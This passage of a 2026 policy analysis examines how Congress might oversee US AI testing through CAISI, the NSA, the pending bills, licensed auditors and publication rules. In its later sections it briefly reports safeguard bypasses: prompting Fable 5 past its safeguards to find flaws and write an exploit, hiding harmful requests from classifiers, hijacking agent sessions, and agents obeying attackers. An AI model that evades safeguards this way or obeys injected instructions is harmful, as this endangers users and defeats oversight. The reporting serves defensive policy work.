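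Van Hollen replied by proposing a different design, with a joint committee of both chambers, stronger oversight by existing committees and a new OTA independent of the executive branch, Giella reported. Schumer's spokesperson said Schumer had been working for months with incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda, and did not mention a new committee. Some of those chairs may have their own plans. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had already published an AI framework that includes a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

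Schumer beat Van Hollen in the election for Senate majority leader on 1 December, and both men said they were ready to work together, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). Schumer's victory probably makes existing committees more likely to lead.

A select committee would be the easiest of these bodies to create, because the Senate can do it by passing a resolution. But opponents can usually prolong the debate unless 60 senators vote to end it, and Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 seats, so supporters would need some Republican votes. A joint committee also needs the House to agree, and a new OTA would normally need money from a spending bill that the president signs. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, supports a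 joint committee as a way to deal with one urgent danger, AI systems that do AI research themselves.

A committee would give some members a reason to spend years learning the subject, as the intelligence committees do, and it could subpoena companies' internal test results. But it would supply technical knowledge only if it hired people who had it. It could also slow legislation down, since select committees usually recommend bills and leave standing committees to write them. A bill that already has to go through Commerce might then have to wait for a second group of senators to finish its hearings.

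### A new office or stronger existing ones?

The best argument for a new OTA is independence. In May 2025 Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, who oversees the Congressional Research Service. The president also appoints the head of GAO, though for a single 15-year term. OTA answered only to a board of legislators from both parties. It could also hire physicists and engineers for their subject knowledge, whereas GAO's technology team works inside an agency whose main job is auditing.

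However, OTA's independence from the president didn't protect it from Congress. GAO is somewhat vulnerable too. House appropriators proposed cutting its budget by about half in 2025, though the final law did not include that cut. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argues that a new OTA will last only if members come to see it as the first place to take a question. That would be difficult for an office whose main product takes two years. If the length of hacking task that models can handle keeps doubling every 5.7 months, it will grow about 9-fold during an 18-month assessment and 18-fold during a two-year one, so measurements taken at the start will be far out of date by publication.

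Slow reports still suit questions that won't change with each model, such as the effect of AI on jobs, the design of a liability law or the case for a licensing system. A careful two-year study of one of these could serve several Congresses. Legislators who must vote next week on a threshold or a budget need quick advice, and GAO or the Congressional Research Service could start providing it sooner than a new agency. OTA took more than a year to open after Congress created it.

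Assuming each specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, a rapid-response team of 15 would cost $4.5 million a year, less than a tenth of OTA's final budget in today's money. GAO is probably the better place for it because it already has cleared staff and a right to records. The team could read CAISI's and the NSA's full results, question the testers and tell members of both parties within days how far to trust the results, so it wouldn't need to test frontier models itself. Congress would have to write that access into law, with a deadline for handing over results, because agencies have refused GAO records despite its general right to them.

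## Deciding where a testing body sits, what it may do and what it may publish

A rapid-response team in Congress could read CAISI's results only while CAISI keeps testing, and in mid-2026 no statute required CAISI to test. The Commerce Department runs the centre by executive decision and can rename it, move it or close it without a vote in Congress. Members of both parties want to write the centre into statute, but they disagree about how much money it should get and whether it should have any power to compel companies.

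### CAISI's leadership and budget in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, but he was out within days. The department said it picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still being onboarded (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

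Fall lasted three months in the post. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July and gave no details of why he left. The department told CyberScoop that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would also serve as CAISI's acting director. In November Raman was still doing both jobs. An acting director can keep the tests running, but one who also runs NIST has little time to negotiate with developers or argue for the centre at the White House. Burns's removal may also put off other candidates from frontier developers, which employ many of the people best able to do the job.

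Accounts of CAISI's budget differ because some leave out a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, about one-eighth of what UK AISI receives. Transformer adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading agencies' technology. That makes about $15 million for the year, and Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

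The table shows how many testers different budgets would pay for if half the money went to staff, at $300,000 each including overheads.

| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Testers |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | CAISI's 2026 appropriation | 17 |
| $15 million | The appropriation plus half the loan | 25 |
| $20 million | The House CAISI bill | 33 |
| $80 million | UK AISI, if CAISI's $10 million is one-eighth as much | 133 |
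| $100 million | The draft Great American AI Act | 167 |

The other half of the $10 million a year has to cover computing, contractors and secure rooms. A large hacking test could cost $300,000 in computing, so that half would pay for only about 17 such tests a year, even if CAISI spent it on nothing else. Seventeen people have to cover hacking, biology, chemistry and Chinese models, and manage agreements with five developers. If three of them work on biology, one resignation removes a third of the biology team.

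A tenfold budget increase would take time to spend well. Going from 17 testers to 167 means recruiting 150 specialists, almost a third as many people as the US Tech Force hired in its first year, and testers are harder to find than general software engineers. Raising the budget in steps over three years would probably waste less money than raising it all at once.

### The House bill's limits on money and staff

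The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would write CAISI into law as part of NIST and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He conceded that nobody yet knew "exactly how much money is required", Roll Call reported. Transformer's sources attributed the low figure to a House rule that prevents bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million.

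An authorisation is only permission to spend. Appropriators decide each year how much an agency gets, so CAISI's statute could authorise $20 million and the agency could still receive $10 million.

The bill's cap on "critical technical experts" may limit the centre more than its budget does. The text of 16 June lets the Commerce Department hire up to 15 people outside the normal pay rules, with a pay ceiling tied to the vice president's salary. The department can hire any number of other staff, but on ordinary federal terms. A budget of $20 million could pay for 33 testers at $300,000, but at least 18 of them would have to accept ordinary pay. Obernolte also tried to remove the cap, but withdrew that amendment too. The draft Great American AI Act, which Cybersecurity Dive describes as giving CAISI $300 million over three years, would also let it pay experts more than the usual limits.

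### Choosing a home agency

The main advantage of housing a testing body at NIST is that developers have little to fear from an agency that cannot fine them or block their products. An engineer can therefore show CAISI an embarrassing result without starting an enforcement case. The House bill would protect this arrangement by barring federal, state and local governments from using information a developer shares with CAISI to regulate the related activity.

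The disadvantages are rank and mission. The director of a centre inside NIST is several levels below the Cabinet, and the Commerce Department exists to promote American business. Transformer reports that some House members have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense Department, because Commerce's aim of economic growth could conflict with safety. The June bill is more modest. It allows but does not require the secretary to study whether to move the centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency within the department.

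The NSA has the expert hackers, classified networks and secure buildings that CAISI lacks. No civilian agency comes close to it in judging whether a model could break into a military system. But its expertise covers only part of what officials need to know, and it has its own conflict of interest because it spies on foreign networks partly by using unrepaired software flaws. If a model finds a valuable new flaw during a test, some people in the agency will want it repaired and others will want to use it. Developers may also lose foreign customers who dislike an American spy agency handling a model before they do.

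The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill from Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI. The department's laboratories have the computers and the weapons scientists with security clearances for the job, but the Genesis Mission gives the department a reason to want powerful models quickly, which could conflict with its role as an evaluator. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict. It both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in a 1974 law, after years of complaints that the commission was too easy on the industry. The conflict is milder at the Commerce Department because CAISI can't fine or license anyone.

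A regulator could require access and act on what it found, but companies would tell it less. It would need lawyers as well as testers, and its decisions would have to withstand legal challenges.

Splitting the work by type of risk means no single agency has to be good at everything. An aide on Senator Maria Cantwell's committee staff told Roll Call that tests for biological and nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while outside testers might be better at examining whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. TRAINS already lets CAISI borrow specialists for some of this testing. The drawback of a split is duplication. According to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, some officials complained in June that EO 14409 had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

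The most practical arrangement is probably for CAISI to manage relations with developers and publish the methods, while the NSA and the Energy Department supply secret tasks and people to judge the answers. The House bill moves in this direction by requiring CAISI's director to consult the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence community, but it does not require any of them to lend staff.

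### Should the NSA set the standard and apply it?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, objects that EO 14409 lets the NSA's director both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. Liu calls this "a concentration of authority with no outside validation". A scoring error in the NSA's benchmark might affect every model the agency tested, and no qualified outsider would be able to notice it.

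The criticism is somewhat too strong about who sets the standard. The Treasury and CISA share the job of developing the benchmark, and the director has to consult several officials before making a determination. The order also doesn't make clear what that determination covers. But consultation is a weak check, because the director doesn't need the officials' agreement and nobody has told them to rerun the test.

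Many agencies write standards and then apply them. The Food and Drug Administration does this for medicines, but it publishes its rules and the reasons for its approvals, and companies can appeal. Here the threshold is secret and the public order has no appeal procedure, which makes combining the two roles more worrying than it would be elsewhere. The NSA's director also decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers, according to Republican Senator Ted Budd's letter to the White House (Budd 2026).

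Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These centres work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a security centre run by MITRE and a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. They have secure buildings and relevant experience, and they don't depend on developers for money. Officials with clearances would still make the final decision. Federal approval of cloud services already works this way. An outside assessor tests the product, then officials decide whether to accept it.

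The proposal would protect the tests from the companies better than from the NSA. The Defense Department sponsors all four centres, and the NSA, part of that department, sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. A contractor may hesitate to tell its sponsor that the sponsor's benchmark is wrong. Most of the Energy Department's laboratories are also federally funded research centres, and one of them would be a more independent choice.

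Time is another difficulty. Liu accepts that an extra assessor would add time and expense but considers this manageable. The government can have a covered model for at most 30 days before trusted partners get it, and an assessor who needed two weeks would use nearly half of that. It might be enough for the assessor to review the benchmark once a year and repeat the tests on a few models after their release. The results would come too late for those models, but the NSA would know that someone would check its work.

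Liu also wants NIST to choose trusted partners using published criteria based on what an organisation does. A hospital network or a maker of widely used security software could then check whether it qualifies. This part of the proposal would require no new assessors and reveal nothing about the secret tests, so the objections to it are weak.

### What the bills would let officials do

Legislators' proposals range from a centre with no powers to a ban on releasing untested models. The most detailed plan is the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte, Lori Trahan and two more members from each party released as a discussion draft on 4 June. It would take CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office, developers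 with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor licensed by CAISI. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger.

The draft stalled largely because another provision would, for three years, override state laws on developing AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs an AI safety group, calling the override a "generational mistake". Transformer judged that the provision had all but ended the draft's chances in this Congress. The sponsors then tried to pass parts of the draft separately.

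One of those parts is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which the same six members introduced on 23 July (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to BillTrack50, it would let the Commerce Secretary order a developer to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk lists civil penalties of up to $10 million and prison terms of up to ten years for violating such an order. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), published the same day, describes a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, which closely matches the FRONTIER Act's emergency power. The FRONTIER Act would also override some state laws, so it could face the same opposition as the June draft.

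The Hawley-Blumenthal bill goes further and would keep a model off the market until it met the bill's safety criteria (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). Cantwell's framework of October 2026 has no legislative text yet. She also co-sponsored a more cautious bill by Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that would write CAISI into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards.

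| Proposal | Body in charge | What developers must do | Strongest power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI, inside NIST | Nothing, since agreements stay voluntary | None | Approved by House Science Committee, June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | CAISI, outside NIST | Publish a framework, report incidents, hire a licensed auditor | Fines of up to $1 million a day | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
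| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | Register, publish a framework, report incidents, accept audits | Orders to suspend a model | In House committees, September 2026 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Pass an evaluation before release | Ban on release, with fines of at least $1 million a day | No action after September 2025, as of June 2026 |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST, with outside testers | Meet standards, accept continuous testing, disclose risks | Undecided | Principles only, October 2026 |

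The more power officials have, the more harm a wrong test result can do. Suppose developers release 100 models in a year and two are dangerous enough to stop. A test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones would, on average, flag about two dangerous models and five safe ones. If officials stopped every flagged model, most of the developers affected would have done nothing wrong. That is tolerable if an order lasts two weeks while a second team repeats the test. It would be much harder to defend if the order lasted a year, or if officials could not show a court the classified evidence.

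Under a pre-approval system, all 100 models would have to wait for approval before release. If CAISI had 17 testers for this work, each would have to test about six models a year on top of the centre's other duties. The centre would either have a long queue or approve models after a superficial check, which may be worse than no approval because customers would trust it. Congress would need to provide most of the money and have most of the testers hired before making approval compulsory.

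An emergency power delays fewer models, but officials can use it in time only if they find the danger before release. It would do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people have already copied. It would be much more useful if combined with a guaranteed period of access.

The House CAISI bill avoids these problems by giving the centre no regulatory power. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that the centre could then do roughly what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better". Legal status might also help it recruit. The June text would end the centre's statutory authority five years after the bill became law, although it authorises money for six budget years. The end date would force Congress to reconsider a design that may have aged badly, but it would also make jobs at the centre look less permanent.

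### Licensing outside auditors

Private auditors could examine more models than a small government team, and they can pay their staff better. Under the Great American AI Act, CAISI would license them as "independent verification organizations". A large developer would have to hire one and give it enough access to company materials to do its job. The auditor would check whether the developer followed its own safety framework and whether that framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, then report to CAISI. CAISI could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or used obsolete methods.

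Fathom, an organisation that promotes this model, argues that competing auditors will improve their methods faster than Congress can amend a statute. Some Republicans also like the general idea. Ted Cruz, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, has said he wants a role for "independent judges" in AI safety.

The weakness is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. In financial auditing, the same arrangement contributed to the failure of Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors' work. The pressure to please clients could be worse in AI because there are few of them. An auditor with two frontier developers as clients may lose half its income if one leaves.

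The June draft would also protect auditors from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. Few insurers might cover auditors without that protection, but it removes one of the main reasons for auditors to be careful. CAISI would have to rely mainly on its power to revoke licences to deter careless audits, and it can't tell a careful audit from a careless one unless its own staff repeat some of the tests. Private auditing therefore needs a competent government tester to check it. According to PolicyRisk, the FRONTIER Act adds rules on conflicts of interest and has GAO monitor whether there are enough auditors.

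CAISI could reduce the pressure further by assigning auditors itself and collecting the money from developers. The June draft would already let it charge fees to both auditors and developers. Fees would make the centre less dependent on annual appropriations, but they might also make it reluctant to upset the handful of companies paying them. The Food and Drug Administration has faced the same criticism since it began charging drug companies for reviews in the 1990s.

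### What the June halt covered

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June 2026 that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while they implemented EO 14409. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the halt as covering reports on the capabilities of leading models. Neither account gives the date of the instruction.

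CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and the joint report on Kimi K3 on 23 July, and it rated GLM-5.3 in September. All three are Chinese models. In November ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That description is too broad for the summer, but it may be accurate for the autumn. UK AISI published the December results on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The pattern suggests that the halt applied mainly to separate reports on American models. CAISI and UK AISI had published such reports in late 2024, describing their pre-release tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment still named American models and gave their scores for comparison.

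Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained that recent evaluations of Chinese models left out findings on propaganda and censorship (Khanna (2026)). The AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study this subject and publish its evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves officials free to withhold them. Khanna's letter, dated 13 August, also asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to explain the halt, the changes of director and the removal of documents about CAISI's testing agreements from the department's website. He wanted answers by 1 September.

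Budd wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June, before the August date that ABC News gives for Congress's questions. He supports the NSA's role and accepts that some information must stay secret. But he asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because outside researchers build on its work and its findings on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models.

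### Deciding what to keep secret

The case for secrecy is serious. If a testing body reports that one model is unusually good at attacking hospital software, criminals learn which model to use, and publishing that before hospitals have repaired the software does more harm than good. Developers may also share less if they expect a bad result to become public just before a launch.

Secrecy makes less sense for a downloadable Chinese model, since an attacker can run the same tests. Secrecy also hides mistakes. Outsiders could question the comparison between Kimi K3 and American models only because CAISI and UK AISI had published their method. If the government publishes bad results about Chinese models and nothing about American ones, readers can't tell whether the American models did well or officials withheld the results, so even accurate reports could look like promotion.

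The right moment to publish depends on what the information would let someone do.

| Information | Main danger in publishing it | When to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Results for a model anyone can download | Small, since anyone can repeat the test | At once |
| Overall results for an unreleased model | Reveals a company's plans to its rivals | On the day of release |
| A software flaw that a model found | Criminals exploit it before anyone repairs it | After the repair, or after a fixed period |
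| Test tasks and classified facts about weapons | Developers train on the answers, or weapon makers learn from them | Never, but outsiders with clearances can review them |

Security researchers already do something similar with software flaws. Many give the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, so the maker has time to act but can't keep it secret indefinitely.

Under the House CAISI bill, the director "may" publish evaluations, so an official could repeat the June halt. The bill also requires CAISI to get a developer's consent before publishing any information the developer provided. That is reasonable for trade secrets, but a company might argue that the rule also covers the results of tests on a model it lent to the centre. Congress could close this gap by stating that test results belong to the government. It could also require a short public summary of each evaluation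 by the day of release, unless the director explained to the relevant committees why even a summary would be dangerous.

Companies publish some government findings themselves. Transformer notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that CAISI found. American readers could therefore learn more about a British agency's tests of these American models than about their own government's tests.

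### Reporting to the White House

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This came after the October plan to move three of the centre's senior officials there. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that political staff will alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" would make AI policy. Others think that being closer to the president could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Testers are more useful when they can attend a meeting about whether to restrict a model than when their report reaches the White House a week later.

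The Commerce Department had not protected the centre's independence before the new arrangement. According to Transformer, the White House removed Burns while CAISI still reported only to Commerce, and the publication halt came two months later. The new arrangement therefore takes away less independence than it first appears to. But by early November it had not brought the hoped-for benefits, since the centre still had $10 million a year and no permanent director.

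Britain has shown that a testing body can be close to the head of government and still publish. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute regularly releases findings about American and Chinese models. The American arrangement may be a problem more because it is informal than because it is close to the White House. Staff with two sets of bosses may not know whose instructions to follow, and Congress has trouble questioning White House advisers, who rarely testify. If an adviser asked a tester to soften a finding, there might be no record of it.

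The House CAISI bill would give CAISI a more formal route to the same influence. Its director would take part in any White House process on AI policy that involves several agencies, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the president's science office. The staff would remain at NIST. However, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, and the June text does not set a fixed term or limit dismissal.

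Congress could go further and make the centre independent, as it did with the National Transportation Safety Board. The board investigates plane crashes and publishes what it finds, but it can't regulate airlines. Congress separated it from the Transportation Department in 1975 so that it could criticise the department freely. Its members serve fixed terms, but in 2025 Trump dismissed one before the term ended, so fixed terms now protect members less than they used to.

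Full independence would be expensive for a centre the size of CAISI. It would need its own lawyers, accountants and personnel office, and a centre with 17 testers can't support many such staff. A duty to publish would cost far less, and so would changing who sends Congress the annual report that the House bill requires. The bill has the Commerce Secretary report on the centre's budget, its staff shortages and the state of foreign AI, and legislators could have CAISI's director send that report instead.

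## What followed from government findings about AI

A testing body can have money, a suitable place in government and the right to publish, and still have no effect on policy. To judge whether a government finding influenced a decision, one can check whether the finding came first, whether the people who decided knew about it, whether they cited it or at least acted in line with it, and whether another cause explains the decision equally well.

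Influence is graded as strong if all four conditions hold, moderate if another cause may have mattered as much, and weak if nobody cited the finding and officials had enough other reasons to decide as they did. It is graded as unproven if the public record doesn't show who knew what and when.

Ruling out other causes is usually the hardest part. If an agency bans a model a week after a bad test result, the test may seem to have caused the ban even though the agency had drafted it the month before. These conditions also exclude some real influence. Officials can act on a classified finding without mentioning it, and if a finding leads them to leave a model alone, there is no decision to trace.

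### Mythos and the executive order of June 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos model from the general public, saying that attackers could weaponize its skill at finding software flaws. The NSA nevertheless got access, as Axios first reported in April. Small Wars Journal describes the arrangement as an example of governments securing frontier AI before the law catches up. ThaiCERT's *U.S. Congress Accelerates Review of “Mythos” AI Model* (2026) describes a closed briefing in May at which members of the House Homeland Security Committee saw the model's abilities first-hand, in a demonstration that Anthropic had designed.

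The government's own findings became public later and in fragments. In mid-June The Economist reported that General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director, had told Senator Mark Warner that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. After the quotation spread, the article's author explained that this had happened in an authorised exercise in which testers combined Mythos with other tools, according to Tom's Hardware. Another official gave the Associated Press a milder version. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) notes that this official spoke of finding flaws within hours, not of exploiting them.

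It isn't clear from these accounts whether the exercise took place before Trump signed EO 14409 on 2 June. Axios reported that by early May the administration was already considering an executive order on cybersecurity and advance clearance of new models, so a later test could have shaped the order but not started work on it. There is no proof that the NSA's test influenced the order. The order's main provision is a classified hacking benchmark in which the NSA's director has the deciding role. Officials who had seen the NSA's results could be expected to write such a provision, but so could officials who had only heard Anthropic describe its model or had read the strong results for Mythos Preview that UK AISI reported in May. Anthropic's own disclosure is more likely to have started the process.

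The May testing agreements are even harder to attribute to a government finding. The Commerce Department linked the renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to the AI Action Plan, which predates Mythos by nine months. Concern about Mythos may have made the other three companies and the White House more eager to sign, but neither NIST nor the department cited a test result as the reason.

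### The export controls on Fable 5

The export controls of 12 June followed a finding by a private company, Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic. Its researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got around the model's safeguards. The model then identified software flaws and in one case wrote code to exploit a flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Officials decided to cut off access, and Trump approved the decision soon afterwards.

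Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and reviewed Amazon's report, thought the research was narrow. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, she said the researchers had used only known flaws and code they had planted flaws in themselves. Officials who had heard about the NSA's exercise may have seen more danger in Amazon's research, because Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and a way around safeguards is only as dangerous as the model behind them. If they did, a government finding contributed to the controls, but no official has said so publicly.

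CAISI's influence is easier to trace at the end of the episode. Anthropic added a classifier, a small AI system that detects and blocks harmful requests. The company said the classifier stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick's department lifted the controls on 30 June. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes his statement that the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

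CAISI probably had a moderate influence on the decision to lift the controls. It is part of Lutnick's department, so he could easily have had its results, and his wording suggests that he relied on some technical analysis. But the government and Anthropic had also been negotiating for more than two weeks, and officials had already let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear at that point what Anthropic had done to satisfy them.

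Anthropic also wrote that CAISI's favourable judgment covered the old safeguards as well as the new ones. If that judgment had been available to officials on 12 June, they might have asked for a repair without cutting off customers around the world. Anthropic had reason to present its old safeguards well, so its account would be more credible if CAISI had published the test.

### DeepSeek bans and the evidence behind them

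The Commerce Department's most visible use of a CAISI evaluation was Lutnick's September 2025 statement on American dominance and the dangers of foreign AI, which publicized a policy the administration already had. A rule or purchase that officials changed because of the results would be a better sign of influence, and limits on government use of DeepSeek are the obvious place to look for one.

Several states acted against DeepSeek before CAISI tested it, drawing on evidence from outside researchers. Virginia's governor banned it from state devices and networks on 11 February 2025, seven months before CAISI's first evaluation. His order cited studies that had found unencrypted data and weak defences against jailbreaks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*. Texas and New York also acted early, and legislators in Georgia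 and Kansas introduced bills that covered other Chinese models as well, as LexBlog reported.

The widest federal ban came after CAISI's evaluations. In summer 2026 Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they had. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, dates Mullin's letter to 26 June, while Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives 24 July as the order's original release date. The department did not publish the order until October. Mullin's main reasons were that DeepSeek keeps data on servers in China and that Chinese law gives the state wide access to it. The sources in his footnotes include DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee's report and a security company's analysis of the iPhone app, but Bot Mutiny does not list CAISI among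 them.

These reasons fit DeepSeek's own app, which CAISI hadn't tested. They are weaker reasons for Mullin's ban on other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, because a downloaded model running on an American server doesn't need to send anything to China. CAISI had better evidence for that part of the order. It had found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were far more likely to obey an attacker's instructions, but Mullin wrote only that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

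CAISI's work may have influenced the order in ways the footnotes don't show. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, which recommended the order, includes a NIST representative. It reviews non-public as well as public information, according to Inside Government Contracts (2025). The public evidence, though, suggests only weak influence. When Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the ban, he pointed to his committee's investigation of DeepSeek (House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026)).

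### The House report of November 2026

CAISI's findings featured more visibly in *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report that Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, released on 20 November 2026. The report examines three American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb's customer assistant, which handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, uses models from Alibaba. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot. DoorDash made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models and said that replacing one of them could take up to six months, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

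The committees had to ask the companies for documents and briefings to find this out, because a downloaded model leaves no sales record and CAISI could not have learned it by testing models. CAISI's tests could, however, supply evidence of how dangerous the models were. In their foreword, the chairmen cite NIST's finding that the newest model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was the open-weight model most capable of hacking. They conclude that in cybersecurity Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" American ones (House Homeland Security Committee).

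NIST's ranking supports only part of that conclusion, since the best open-weight model could still be far behind the best closed one. For the comparison with American models, the chairmen relied on a report from a US developer that competes with Zhipu. It found that the Zhipu model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. That finding may well be right, but government testers exist to check claims like this.

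The committees opened their investigation in April, five months before CAISI rated the Zhipu model, so the rating can't have prompted it. They also used classified briefings and a September advisory in which the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese developers of copying American models' abilities on a large scale. CAISI had a moderate influence on the report, mainly on its argument about hacking. The report only advises Congress. Its 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal systems, with narrow exceptions, and evaluating such models systematically. If Congress acts on the recommendation to evaluate them, CAISI's findings will have helped increase demand for testing.

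Reassuring findings have had less visible effect. Shen wrote in July that Kimi K3's poor hacking scores challenged Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese AI, but no known decision followed from them. The chairmen had newer evidence by November, so they weren't necessarily ignoring the earlier result. Still, if officials act only on alarming findings, an accurate test will be little more useful to them than one that exaggerates the danger.

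### Flaws that companies fixed

The best evidence that government tests change anything comes from the developers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how both institutes attacked several versions of the classifiers that protect the company's models, some before release. The institutes found ways to hide harmful requests from the classifiers, and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses. One general method of evading the safeguards exposed a deeper problem, so the company restructured the system instead of blocking only that method.

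OpenAI similarly reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user. It said the flaws could together let an attacker take over a user's session, and that it had fixed them within one business day. CyberScoop describes the flaws government researchers found at the two companies as previously undiscovered.

These cases meet all four conditions. The engineers received a specific finding, made a specific repair and said why they had made it. They might have found the same flaws later through their own tests or by rewarding outside researchers, but that wouldn't explain why they made the repairs when they did. The influence is strong if the companies' accounts are accurate, but both companies had an interest in showing that they cooperated with the government. Anthropic also usually reports the two institutes' findings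 together, so readers can't tell how much credit belongs to CAISI and how much to its larger British counterpart.

One reason for this success is that few people have to agree. Once a tester shows an engineer that an attack works, the engineer can change the system that week without a vote or a legal review. The company also wants to fix the flaw because it threatens customers. Following a recommendation not to sell a model, however, would reduce the company's revenue, and the published accounts contain no example of a developer cancelling a release because of such a finding.

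Anthropic also helped by giving the testers models with and without safeguards, documents on how the safeguards worked, and the classifiers' scores during attacks. Anthropic and the testers were in touch every day during critical periods. With only the public product, the testers would have had to guess why an attack failed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

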